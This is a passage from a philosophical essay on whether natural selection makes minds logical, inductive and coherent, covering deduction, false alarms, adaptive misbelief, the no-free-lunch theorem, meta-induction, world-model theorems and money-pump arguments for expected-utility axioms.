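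Many minds do not seem to be like that. In experiments by John Garcia and his colleagues, which Stich reports, rats ate or drank something with a distinctive flavour and then received enough radiation to make them ill. After one episode they avoided the flavour, even if the radiation came up to twelve hours after the meal. They did not learn to avoid the cage where they had eaten, or food pellets of a distinctive size. Rats seem to have a special mechanism for linking taste with illness, and it works very well for them.

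Cosmides and Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, argue that a very large part of human thought also depends on specialised programs, for tasks such as navigating, choosing a mate and avoiding bad food. They accept that people can improvise solutions to new problems, but they think this ability is hard to build and hard for selection to produce, and that it may have come from bundling together many specialised abilities that evolved earlier.

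Some evidence about people supports the same conclusion. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and four cards show, say, E, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards you must turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule. Stich reports that in one group of 128 university students who tried a puzzle of this form, five got it right. When the rule was that a sealed letter must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 out of 24 people got it right. The two puzzles have the same logic, so a mind that applied one rule for "if" to every subject should not find the stamp version so much easier.

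Schechter attributes most such errors to misapplying good rules, so he could answer that unfamiliar material makes a general rule harder to apply. The scores alone cannot show whether that answer is right. In *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, Feldman similarly objects that some of Stich's criticisms depend on unsubstantiated interpretations of psychological experiments.

A general rule probably takes fewer resources if an animal already thinks about predators, berries and rivals in a common format.

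A rat's link between taste and illness works on its own, so adding another special link may take fewer resources than building the common format. The by-product answer can explain why creatures with an all-purpose "or" and "not" have rules that apply even to Mars, but not how they had the resources for those all-purpose concepts. The questions Schechter leaves open include what resources deduction requires and why humans are special.

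### False alarms and misses

A more general objection is that selection rewards whatever leaves descendants, and truth only where it helps. Elliott Sober made points of this kind in 1981, and Stich developed them in 1985 and again in a 1990 book. (Alvin Plantinga's argument that evolution gives us reason to distrust our minds altogether is more radical.)

Part of the objection is that evolution does not always produce the best mechanism for a task. The best one may be biologically impossible, the population may be unable to reach it, or chance may remove it. Schechter grants this but replies that evolution can still be likely to produce mechanisms that help a great deal.

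The mechanism that best helps an organism survive may not be the most accurate. Accuracy takes time, energy and brain tissue, and some mistakes do much more harm than others. Stich suspects that most illnesses in wild rats come from infections that food does not carry. If so, most of the beliefs that rats form about harmful flavours are false, assuming that rats have beliefs. He has no figures, but says that this would not puzzle a biologist, because a rat loses little by avoiding safe food and may die from eating harmful food.

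To see how large the effect can be, suppose an antelope hears 1,000 rustles in the grass, and a predator is behind 20 of them. The antelope loses one unit of feeding each time it runs when no predator is there. If it fails to run from a predator, its loss is 100 units greater than if it had run.

| | Calm antelope | Jumpy antelope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predators missed, out of 20 | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms, out of 980 | 49 | 294 |
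| Correct judgements | 94.6% | 70.5% |
| Total cost in units | 549 | 394 |

The jumpy antelope is wrong more than five times as often and still has the higher expected fitness. When it runs, a predator is there in only 19 cases out of 313, or about 6 per cent. It runs from four more predators but has 245 more false alarms, so it does better only if a miss reduces its fitness by more than about 61 false alarms do.

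An antelope that made no mistakes would do better than both of them. Roche and Sober prove a general version of this in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*. If all the animals judge the same statement, and a true belief always adds more to fitness than a false one, then lowering either error rate raises expected fitness. The jumpy antelope has the advantage only because it cannot reduce its misses without having more false alarms.

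When animals judge different statements, one that is never wrong can do worse than one that sometimes is. Roche and Sober imagine a frog that cannot tell flies from pellets and believes only "that is a fly or a pellet", and only when it is true. Another frog tries to tell them apart and sometimes gets it wrong. Suppose that out of ten passing objects three are flies, five are pellets and two are neither, and that eating a fly gains a frog 10 units while eating a pellet loses it 20. If the infallible frog eats everything it believes is a fly or a pellet, it gains 30 and loses 100. If it never eats, it gains nothing. A frog that eats only what it takes to be flies, but mistakes one fly in ten for a pellet and one pellet in ten for a fly, gains 27 on average and loses 10, so it does better than the infallible frog whether or not that frog eats. Peirce's phrase about uniting security with fruitfulness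 fits this case, since the infallible frog's belief is secure but doesn't help it choose what to eat.

Roche and Sober offer this as a possibility, though they think similar conditions are common in nature, where harmful things to eat often outnumber good ones. But neither the frog nor the antelope has broken a rule of logic. The antelope is guessing about the world when it takes a rustle for a predator, and it still gains by then reasoning validly about which grove the predator is in. When one kind of mistake does more harm than another, selection can allow false premises to persist, but it is much less likely to favour invalid rules.

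### Which false beliefs could be adaptive

The jumpy antelope may not believe anything false. In *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009), McKay and Dennett look for false beliefs that selection has favoured for their own effects, and they rule out most of the candidates. They exclude beliefs that help only by lucky accident, because selection acts on regular patterns. For example, if Harry correctly believes that his flight leaves at 7:45, catches it and dies in a crash, a false belief about the time would have saved him, but only by chance. They also exclude delusions that follow brain damage, because these come from a breakdown.

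Caution does not require false belief. We look both ways before crossing a road that we are almost certain is empty, and an antelope could likewise run when in doubt. With the losses in the example, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 101. An antelope that correctly put the chance at 6 per cent would run every time the jumpy one did, but its beliefs would be accurate and coherent. Much of the evidence that errors are useful may therefore be evidence of sensible action under uncertainty.

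McKay and Dennett also consider Robert Trivers's proposal that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more convincingly. One problem is that a liar who believes his own false story about where food is cannot find it himself. Belief in gods who punish cheats might keep people from cheating and getting caught, but McKay and Dennett find no strong evidence that the belief itself causes the change in behaviour seen in the experiments.

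The only candidate they accept is the *positive illusion*, an unrealistically favourable view of oneself, one's prospects or one's family. In one study, 95 per cent of people rated their partner above the average partner for intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and humour. Such a view might keep parents together while a child is young. Illusions may also affect health directly. A 1994 study followed gay men with AIDS when few could expect to live long. Those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis, reported health and number of symptoms.

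This is suggestive but does not establish much about evolution. Some of the hopeful men may have been less ill in ways that nobody measured, and living longer does not necessarily mean leaving more descendants. Millikan (2010), whose account of biological function McKay and Dennett rely on, questions whether even positive illusions qualify as adaptive false beliefs. Sperber (2009), in *Culturally transmitted misbeliefs*, thinks that few if any of the false beliefs people get from one another are adaptations. But McKay and Dennett's reply, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), mentions other critics who found the evidence for adaptive false belief obvious and widespread.

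If positive illusions do improve an organism's chances, Peirce was right that an animal can benefit from a mind full of pleasing visions. But such beliefs help whether or not they are true. A father's high opinion of his daughter makes him a more devoted parent even if she really is exceptional. These beliefs also don't involve bad logic, since a man can overrate his driving and still reason validly from that belief. McKay and Dennett themselves conclude that true beliefs usually serve survival better than false ones.

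### Deduction as a tool for planning

Schechter agrees that the fittest mechanism is not always the most accurate, but he thinks deduction is a special case. Selection can bias a predator detector towards false alarms because it detects only predators, whereas animals can use a rule of deduction to reason about many subjects. An animal that uses "A or B; not B; so A" may conclude that a leopard is in the grove or that fruit is there. A bias towards believing the conclusion would make the animal cautious in the first case and send it looking for fruit that isn't there in the second.

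Deduction is also slow, so it is little help in escaping an attacking leopard. Many psychologists distinguish quick, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and Schechter puts deduction in the slow kind. He infers that it is for occasions when being right matters a lot and there is time to think. His main suggestion, which he owes to Paul Boghossian, is long-term planning. For example, a group may work out how to reach its winter hunting ground, or what to do if the river floods. Such plans combine information from many sources, mistakes in them can have serious consequences, and nobody has to decide at once.

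A rule of reasoning that is nearly always right may be good enough for a single decision but much too unreliable for a long plan. Suppose a plan takes twenty steps of reasoning, and each step has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Valid rules add no errors of their own, although a false premise can still ruin the plan.

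If planning is what made highly reliable deduction worth the resources it takes, however, only creatures that plan would benefit. Most animals would gain little from it, and a careless reasoner could do well among rivals that don't plan. Schechter also mentions other tasks that might have favoured good reasoning, including competing within groups, cooperating in foraging, working out which animal left a trace, and impressing mates. He does not try to choose between them.

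Schechter calls his account a "(very rough) sketch", and does not claim that its details are right or even that some evolutionary explanation must be right. The sketch leaves open how genes could encode rules of inference and what intermediate stages came between animals without deduction and animals with it. This is enough for his purpose, which is only to show that we could have become reliable about an objective logic without a miracle. Anyone who claims that illogical minds die out needs to show an actual difference in survival and estimate its size. His groves and glasses are imagined cases, and he cites no study that compares the offspring of animals that make such inferences with the offspring of animals that do not.

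## Minds that reject induction and causal regularity

A group planning its route to a winter hunting ground needs beliefs about where the herds will be. Those beliefs have to come from induction, because the herds' past movements don't logically rule out their going somewhere new this year. Quine's claim that selection removes creatures with bad inductive habits therefore has to be argued separately from claims about deductive logic.

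### A consistent mind that expects the opposite

Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time. Three minds that do not know this have watched 100 tosses, 90 of them heads. The first uses Laplace's rule of succession, so it gives the next toss a (90 + 1)/(100 + 2) chance of heads, or about 0.89. The second reverses the rule by counting tails where Laplace counts heads, which gives (10 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.11. The third considers every sequence of heads and tails equally likely, so it gives heads a chance of 1/2 however many tosses it has seen.

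If they have to guess the next toss, the first mind guesses heads and is right nine times in ten. The reversed mind guesses tails and is right one time in ten, and the third is right about half the time.

All three are coherent. Any rule for the next toss gives a probability distribution over whole sequences if we multiply its probabilities toss by toss. For two tosses, the reversed rule gives two heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, two tails the same, and heads-tails and tails-heads 1/3 each. Laplace's rule gives 1/3 to each uniform pair and 1/6 to each mixed pair. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, and the two minds disagree only about which sequences to expect.

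In the example of the predator and the two groves, an animal with an invalid rule did no worse than one that drew no conclusion. A reversed inductive rule can do more harm. Suppose fruit ripens in the north wood on nine days in ten and in the south wood on the others. A forager that learns in the ordinary way goes north and eats on nine days in ten. One that picks a wood at random eats on five, and one with the reversed rule goes south and eats on one. If foragers need to eat on three days in ten to survive, the reversed forager starves even without rivals, while the random one may last until others compete with it for the fruit.

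### When the opposite is the right thing to expect

The reversed rule sometimes succeeds. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Schurz (2019) compares a majority rule, which predicts whichever outcome has been more frequent so far, with a reversed rule, which predicts the other outcome, on the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. When the counts are tied, the majority rule predicts 1 and the reversed rule predicts 0. The majority rule therefore gets every prediction wrong, which means the reversed rule gets every one right.

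| Share of correct guesses in the long run | Coin with 90% heads | Strict alternation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority rule | 90% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed rule | 10% | 100% |

Alternation is as regular as an unbroken run of heads, and the reversed rule happens to fit it. A subtler inductive rule, which uses pairs of events, would do equally well by predicting that the pair 01 will recur. But Schurz shows that if the pattern 1001 repeats forever, the pair rule is always wrong and its reversal is always right. A rule that uses blocks of four would predict that pattern correctly but fail on a longer one. "Expect the future to resemble the past" is therefore not yet a rule of prediction, since it doesn't specify in what respect the two should be alike.

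Drawing from a limited supply without replacement also favours the reversed rule. Suppose somebody draws six red balls and three white ones, without putting any back, from a barrel that held ten of each. Four reds and seven whites remain, so the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. Laplace's rule gives 7/11, while the reversed rule gives the correct value, (3 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 4/11.

A flower that a nectar-drinking animal has just emptied is much like this barrel. Hummingbirds cannot see whether a flower holds nectar, so they have to remember which ones they have drained and skip them, as *Hummingbirds modify their routes to avoid a poor location* explains. Honeybees can manage with less memory, because they leave a repellent scent on the flowers they visit and reject those they have visited recently, according to *Numerical Cognition in Bees and Other Insects*. Rufous hummingbirds return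 to artificial flowers about every ten minutes, once the flowers are full again. They avoid empty flowers and return to full ones because nectar takes time to come back, though someone who watched for only a minute might think they expect every success to be followed by a failure.

Some animals can learn how often to expect a change. In an experiment with nectar-feeding bats, two flowers repeatedly swapped which one gave a reward. A bat that left a flower after a single failure would have lost only one reward per swap. According to *Serial reversal learning in nectar-feeding bats*, the bats did not adopt this strategy, but within five swaps they had become quicker to try the other flower after a failure.

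Avoiding used flowers is worthwhile only where past visits predict how much nectar is left. Some bumblebees rob flowers by taking nectar through a hole in the side, and the hole shows that a robber has been there. *The Hole Truth* describes a place where nectar levels varied so much that a hole was not very informative, so skipping flowers with holes might not have been worth a bee's time. The youngest flowers were the least likely to have holes, but they also held very little nectar, so a bee could do better by robbing an older flower again than by being the first to rob a young one.

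### Can survival justify induction?

Animals that learn from experience are everywhere and reversed foragers are not, but David Hume's 1739 argument against justifying induction also applies to using this history to decide which kind of mind is right. According to Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, Hume noticed that when we infer that the next loaf of bread will nourish us because past loaves did, we assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. He argued that demonstrative reasoning, the kind we use in mathematics, cannot support this assumption, because "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". Reasoning from experience cannot support it either, because such reasoning already relies on it.

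The step from "inductive minds have survived" to "inductive minds will survive" is itself an induction. A mind that follows *counter-induction*, the policy of expecting the opposite of what induction predicts, can argue that minds like it have always died young and so will flourish from now on. The philosopher Wesley Salmon similarly pointed out in 1957 that the policy's past failures would persuade a consistent counter-inductivist that it was about to succeed. Such a mind could not correct itself by looking at its own record, so only selection or outside interference could remove it.

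We can calculate that the reversed forager starves if fruit keeps ripening in the same pattern, and Hume's argument does not affect that calculation. But to predict that reversed minds will keep dying out, we also need the claim that the pattern will continue, and Hume's argument blocks that claim.

Hume thought that habit, not reasoning, leads us to expect heat from a flame. He described the agreement between our habits and the course of nature as a kind of "pre-established harmony". Natural selection could explain that harmony, but only for environments like those of our ancestors. In 1912 Bertrand Russell gave the example of a chicken whose habits fitted all the evidence it had, until the owner who had fed it every day of its life wrung its neck.

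### Selection in a lawless world

The *no-free-lunch theorem* makes Hume's doubt more radical. According to the theorem, if every sequence of events is equally likely, then every rule for predicting the next event from the earlier ones has the same chance of making any given number of correct predictions. David Wolpert proved a general version in 1996, and Schurz gives a short proof for sequences of 0s and 1s.

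To see why, suppose the majority rule's record is hit, miss, hit. Only the sequence 1, 0, 1 produces this record. The rule starts by predicting 1, so a hit means that the first event is 1. It predicts 1 again, so a miss means that the second event is 0. The counts are now level and the rule predicts 1, so a hit means that the third event is 1. The same method gives exactly one sequence for each rule and record. Over three rounds, every rule therefore gets all three predictions right in one of the eight sequences, two right in three sequences, one right in another three, and none right in the last. In general, the chance of *k* hits in *n* rounds is the same as the chance of *k* heads in *n* tosses of a fair coin.

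Roger White argued in 2015 that sequences in which induction works far outnumber those in which it does not. Schurz uses the theorem against this claim, which is false if we count sequences one by one.

Selection could not favour inductive minds in a world without causal regularity. Suppose there are 1,024 types of predictor, each with a one-half chance of being wrong in every round, and a single mistake kills. After ten rounds, one type will be left on average, but despite its perfect record, its chance of being wrong in the eleventh is still one half. The types differed in success but not in fitness, which is *expected* success, so all the changes in the population were due to chance.

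However, a completely lawless world would not contain populations. Selection requires offspring to resemble their parents, and this resemblance is a causal regularity, as is the working of a heart or a leaf. Some things must therefore be regular wherever there is selection, although what an animal tries to predict may not be. If bodies were regular but the weather was lawless, selection would not favour one rule for forecasting the weather over another. It would probably favour animals that spent no energy on forecasting it.

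The assumption that all sequences are equally likely is not neutral either. It gives 90 or more heads in 100 tosses a chance of about 1 in 65 quadrillion. The third mind in the coin example makes this assumption, and it learns nothing from any number of tosses. The theorem shows that logic alone gives inductive minds no advantage in prediction, but they may still have a very large one in the environments where animals live.

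### Following whichever predictor has done best

Schurz accepts that nobody can prove in advance that induction will succeed. He argues for a strategy he calls *meta-induction*, which applies induction to methods of prediction instead of events. A meta-inductive predictor looks at its rivals' track records and uses their predictions to make its own. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, calls the proposal a refinement of Hans Reichenbach's pragmatic justification, which holds that induction is the best policy for anyone who wants to predict successfully, whether or not it works.

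The simplest version copies whichever rival is in the lead. This can fail badly because a deceptive rival could start making mistakes as soon as the predictor copies it. Schurz's preferred version takes a weighted average of all the rivals' predictions, and each rival's weight grows exponentially with its past successes. Suppose the only rivals are the majority rule and the reversed rule. If the majority rule has been right nine times in ten rounds and the reversed rule once, the majority rule has about 290 times as much weight.

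A result from machine learning limits how far this predictor can fall behind. With *m* rivals, after *n* rounds, the best rival's average score exceeds the meta-inductive predictor's by at most

1.77 × √(ln *m* / *n*).

With ten rivals, the gap is at most 0.27 after 100 rounds, 0.085 after 1,000 and 0.027 after 10,000. These limits hold for every possible sequence of events, including one designed to defeat the predictor.

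*No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-induction* (2022) argues that the bound can be reconciled with the no-free-lunch theorem. The bound compares the predictor with its best rival, not with chance. If all sequences are equally likely, every rival's success rate will almost certainly settle at one half, so following the best of them gains nothing. Wolpert objected that Schurz's account favours a different distribution, one that gives equal weight to every frequency of 1s. Schurz replies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023) that meta-induction is not tied to any distribution. He seems to be right about the bound, which holds for each sequence separately and does not involve probabilities.

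But the guarantee has serious limits for a living creature. If every rival predicts badly, the meta-inductive predictor may too. It also has to see its rivals' predictions and track their records. A gap of 0.27 over the first hundred rounds could kill an animal long before the bound becomes small. An animal often cannot average its options, since it has to go to one wood or the other. It could choose at random in proportion to the weights, but the guarantee then covers only its expected success, and only if events do not depend on the outcome of its random choice.

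Meta-induction also does not guarantee that ordinary induction will outperform competing methods. Schurz argues from experience that induction has so far had a better record than methods such as soothsaying and astrology, so a meta-inductive predictor should favour it. This justifies staying with induction unless another method does better.

A population under selection behaves much like Schurz's weighted average. If each correct prediction multiplies a type's numbers by the same factor, the type's share of the population depends exponentially on its successes, just as a method's weight does in Schurz's average. No individual has to compare records. As with the average, the result depends on the presence of good rivals, which is the third premise of the argument about selection.

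### What coping with change requires

Prediction does not always require knowledge of causes. A hyena that walks towards circling vultures because it believes vultures produce carcasses will find as much meat as one that knows carcasses attract vultures. Their success would differ only if something interfered with the usual link between vultures and carcasses, for example if somebody released tame vultures over an empty plain.

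*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt 2024) proves a general theorem about such interference. If an agent makes nearly the best decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, which specifies which variables affect which others and how probable each effect is. The changes are *local interventions*, which set a variable to a new value regardless of the other variables, and random mixtures of these. Releasing the tame vultures would be a local intervention.

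Richens and Everitt's proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. In a simple example, an animal gets 1 unit of benefit from drinking at a clean pool, nothing from a dirty one, and always 0.4 units from a stream. An experimenter makes it rain and then, with probability *p*, also cleans the pool. The animal knows *p*. If *q* is the probability that the pool stays clean after rain, the pool is clean with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*. An animal that always chooses well will switch from the stream to the pool when this passes 0.4. Suppose it switches at *p* = 0.25. Then 0.25 + 0.75*q* = 0.4, so *q* = 0.2, and we have learned how rain affects the pool from where the animal drinks. The proof shows that, with enough interventions, we can recover every variable that influences the benefit and all the causal links between them.

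If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, its causal model is only approximate. For small shortfalls, the error in the model's probabilities is at most proportional to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with a good causal model can use it to find good decisions. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. If the doctor cannot experiment on the patients, deciding well there requires knowing how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

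The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent copes with interventions on every variable in the environment, not just a few.
- The best decision depends on the environment. If drinking at the stream were always best, the animal could do it without knowing anything about rain.
- The agent's decision does not change the conditions that determine its benefit. Richens and Everitt expect that the result would hold without this.
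- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions in which a variable matters but never affects the average benefit.

The first assumption matters most for selection. The mistaken hyena does not meet it, because nobody moves the vultures, and so it can prosper for as long as its surroundings stay the same. Selection would act against its mistake once vultures appeared without carcasses, or carcasses without vultures, often enough to affect how much the hyena ate.

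### What planning requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a companion theorem about agents that pursue many goals in a single environment. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. If an agent succeeds at every such goal of up to *n* steps at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, then anyone who knows how it would act can work out how its environment responds to each action.

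For example, suppose that a lever sometimes opens a door. We offer the agent a choice of two goals: to have the door open at most 20 times in 100 pulls, or more than 20 times. We then repeat the question with other numbers. If the lever works three times in ten, an agent that chooses well will change its answer at about 30, which tells us roughly how often the lever works. If the true probability of some result is *P*, the estimate is wrong by at most

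√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error could be as large as 0.75 for two-step goals, so the bound is almost useless. The possible error falls to 0.11 for 51 steps and 0.03 for 501. The agent can still be ignorant of rare events, because if *P* is 0.001, the possible error at 51 steps is nearly seven times *P*.

The researchers also tested the idea on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them. Even so, the average error in the recovered model shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

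The bound gives no information about an agent whose goals are only one step long, and a second theorem shows why. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need to know how likely that result is. It can choose the better of two levers whether they work 90 and 80 per cent of the time or 2 and 1 per cent of the time, so an observer cannot tell from its choices which pair of rates is correct. A bacterium that swims towards sugar could be like this, needing only a response that works and no model of where its swimming will take it later.

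An agent may plan well without knowing which way causation runs. If vultures and carcasses always appear together, a hyena can make plans that involve both without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar environment.

Their theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed laws, and that the agent can observe everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that cannot observe everything. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which fits natural selection poorly because a dead animal cannot come back to life. Richens and colleagues still suggest that the risk of death could have led animals to acquire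 world models, because an animal that may die at its first failure has to succeed without practice.

In both theorems, "learned" means only that the agent's pattern of decisions contains the information in the model. The agent need not use the model to plan or have any beliefs about causes, so a philosopher who denied that causes exist could satisfy both theorems by behaving sensibly. The theorems rule out an agent that is highly capable across many changes or many long goals while its behaviour ignores how the world works. Selection does not require that much capability. It favours whichever type does better than its actual rivals, and in a stable niche a few fixed responses may be enough.

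### When selection favours false causes

Animals can also go wrong by believing in too many causes. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner fed hungry pigeons at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and most of them began to repeat some movement, such as turning in circles, as if it brought the food. The birds may have made this mistake because they had no way to find out more. Inside Science reports that in a 1977 experiment by Peter Killeen, pigeons did as well as people at judging whether an outcome was due to their own action or to chance.

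Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko worked out in 2009 when selection would favour acting on a causal connection that is usually absent. Let *p* be the probability that one event really is connected with another, *b* the benefit of responding when it is, and *c* the cost of responding. In its simplest form, their condition is

*p* × *b* > *c*.

If fleeing from a rustle lowers a mouse's fitness by 1 unit, and fleeing from a real cat prevents a loss of 50, selection favours fleeing whenever cats cause more than 2 per cent of rustles. The same calculation explains why selection favoured the jumpy antelope.

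Foster and Kokko add that selection can also favour responses to events that are never connected, if the animal cannot easily tell them apart from events that sometimes are. Suppose half the rustles come from the grass, where cats cause 6 per cent of them, and half from the treetops, where cats cause none. If a mouse cannot distinguish the two, cats cause 3 per cent of the rustles it hears, so it should flee from all of them. Over 100 rustles it gains 150 units and loses 100. A mouse that fled only from rustles in the grass would gain the same 150 and lose only 50. But if telling the sounds apart required senses or brain tissue that used up more than the 50 units saved, selection would favour the mouse that fled from every rustle.

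A mouse with this kind of superstition still responds to a causal regularity, because its fear of treetops depends on a real connection between cats and rustles in the grass. But the inequality can also favour ignoring a real connection. If cats caused only one rustle in a hundred, fleeing would prevent an average loss of half a unit per rustle but use up a whole unit. Mice that ignored rustles would then leave more descendants than mice that fled.

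## How inconsistency is turned into loss

A mouse that ignores rustles does badly only where cats are common. Inconsistent preferences and probabilities are supposed to be more dangerous, because a clever trader could use them to make an agent lose no matter what the world is like. If this is right, the truth of premise 2, that the fault makes the agent lose resources or offspring, depends on whom the agent deals with rather than on dangers such as cats.

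### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. These preferences violate *transitivity*, which requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. The agent holds A, and it would pay more than one unit of money for each swap it prefers. A trader who owns B and C makes three offers:

1. The agent gives up A and one unit, and gets C.
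2. It gives up C and one unit, and gets B.
3. It gives up B and one unit, and gets A.

The agent prefers what it gets in each trade, but after the third it holds A again and is three units poorer. The trader has B and C again, so he can repeat the trades and gain three more units each round. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together are certain to leave it worse off.

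Such a cycle can arise without any confusion. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, describes a company board whose three members are each consistent. Say that Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies compete ruthlessly, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Bales infers that pumps presumably pose no serious threat to them, or that the benefits of voting outweigh the risk.

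One reason may be how much the pump needs:

- The trader knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and owns the right goods.
- He can trade with the agent repeatedly. After a single trade, the agent merely has something it prefers, at a price it was willing to pay.
- The agent does not learn from its losses.
- It does not look ahead.
- Each swap costs the trader less than one unit in time, transport and fees.

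Bales notes that events can sometimes take the trader's place. An animal that preferred feeding ground A to B, B to C, and C to A could use up energy walking in circles. This kind of pump seems the most relevant to natural selection, since few animals trade. But the animal would lose only what its circumstances happened to make it lose, whereas a trader could look for the inconsistency that is easiest to exploit.

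An agent that looks ahead can avoid the simple pump. Suppose it knows all three offers in advance, and the trader leaves as soon as the agent refuses one. The agent can see that if it ever holds B, it will pay to get A. Trading C for B would therefore leave it with A and two units less than if it had kept C, and it prefers C to A even at the same price. So it pays one unit for C and refuses the next offer.

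A better-designed pump works on this agent too. The trader again meets an agent that holds A, and announces three offers, of which it can accept only one. The first is to leave at once for one unit. If the agent refuses, he will offer a free swap of A for B, and if it refuses that, a free swap of A for C. The agent reasons backwards. It would accept the last offer, because it prefers C to A, so it would accept B at the second offer, because it prefers B to C. Unless it pays at the start, then, it will end up with B, and it would rather have A and one unit less. It therefore pays the trader to leave, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

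Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, the strongest defence of this kind of reasoning, relies on pumps that work even when the agent knows every offer in advance. This answers the objection that only a short-sighted agent would lose. But the pumps still require a trader to make the offers, and an agent that could bind itself in advance to refuse every offer would lose nothing.

Consistency also gives an agent little protection against exploitation by other people. Bales points out that fraudsters use false information, employers and armies use power, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. All of these work even on an agent with perfectly consistent preferences. Making every preference fit together also takes effort that an agent might better use to learn about prices, and the calculations become too large to do exactly if the agent distinguishes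 very many possible situations. Premise 2 requires a net loss, and an agent that tolerates a few cycles may not suffer one once the saved effort is counted.

### The axioms of expected utility

Transitivity is one of four axioms in a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The axioms are about preferences between *lotteries*, which give each possible outcome a probability. The lottery *p*A + (1 − *p*)C yields A with probability *p* and C otherwise, where 0 < *p* < 1.

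- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** as defined above, with A, B and C now standing for lotteries.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers *p*A + (1 − *p*)C to *p*B + (1 − *p*)C, for every C and every *p*.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B, and some other lottery between A and C is worse than B.

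If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a *utility function* that gives each outcome a number, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. For instance, a fair coin toss that yields a utility of 10 on heads and −4 on tails has an average utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, adds that competition may in time select for agents that behave like maximisers, because an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to go round a cycle of trades. The theorem alone does not support this claim, since it relates axioms to utility functions, not to loss. Someone also has to show, for each axiom, how an agent that violates it would lose. Bales, drawing on Gustafsson, finds that philosophers have produced sure-loss arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity.

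The argument for independence works well on a version of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, but prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Suppose such a person has a ticket that pays $1 million if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and 11 of the 100 balls are red. For one dollar, a trader offers to change the prize to a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. The ticket would then carry a 10 per cent chance of $5 million (0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10), so the person accepts. If the ball is red, the trader offers to change the prize back to a certain million for another dollar, and the person accepts again. They end up with either $1 million less two dollars, or nothing less one dollar. Whichever ball comes out, they would have done better to keep the original ticket. (As before, someone who saw the second offer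 coming would refuse the first.)

Continuity is different. Suppose a man prefers a good dinner to a plain one, and a plain dinner to losing a hand, but will not accept any risk of losing a hand, however small, for a better dinner. If he still prefers the good dinner to the plain one when it costs a penny extra, he must also prefer it to a good dinner with any risk to his hand. He will therefore pay the penny to remove that risk, whether it is 10 per cent or one in a trillion.

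Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation". It is not a sure loss, because the man is better off for having paid his penny in the rare case where he would otherwise have lost the hand. He could end up badly off if tiny risks came up all the time and he needed the pennies for food, but that would depend on his surroundings, just as the mouse's success depends on the cats.

Bales argues that an agent like this would probably refuse to pay a swindler £100 for a promise of something infinitely valuable. The swindler may be lying, so the agent would probably judge that there are better ways to pursue infinite value with the money. So as far as anyone has shown, an agent can violate continuity, avoid every sure loss and still lack the kind of utility function that the theorem describes.

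Gustafsson argues that the axioms are requirements of rationality, and for that purpose it's enough that a trader *could* money-pump an agent that violated them. But premise 2 is about selection, which needs real losses. Bales says, in effect, that immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation has no benefits.

### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that completeness is a substantive requirement, even though an agent that has to choose will choose something. Someone indifferent between two piles of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pile gains an extra dollar. But a person with no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. Completeness rules out such gaps, so an agent that has them does not maximise expected utility.

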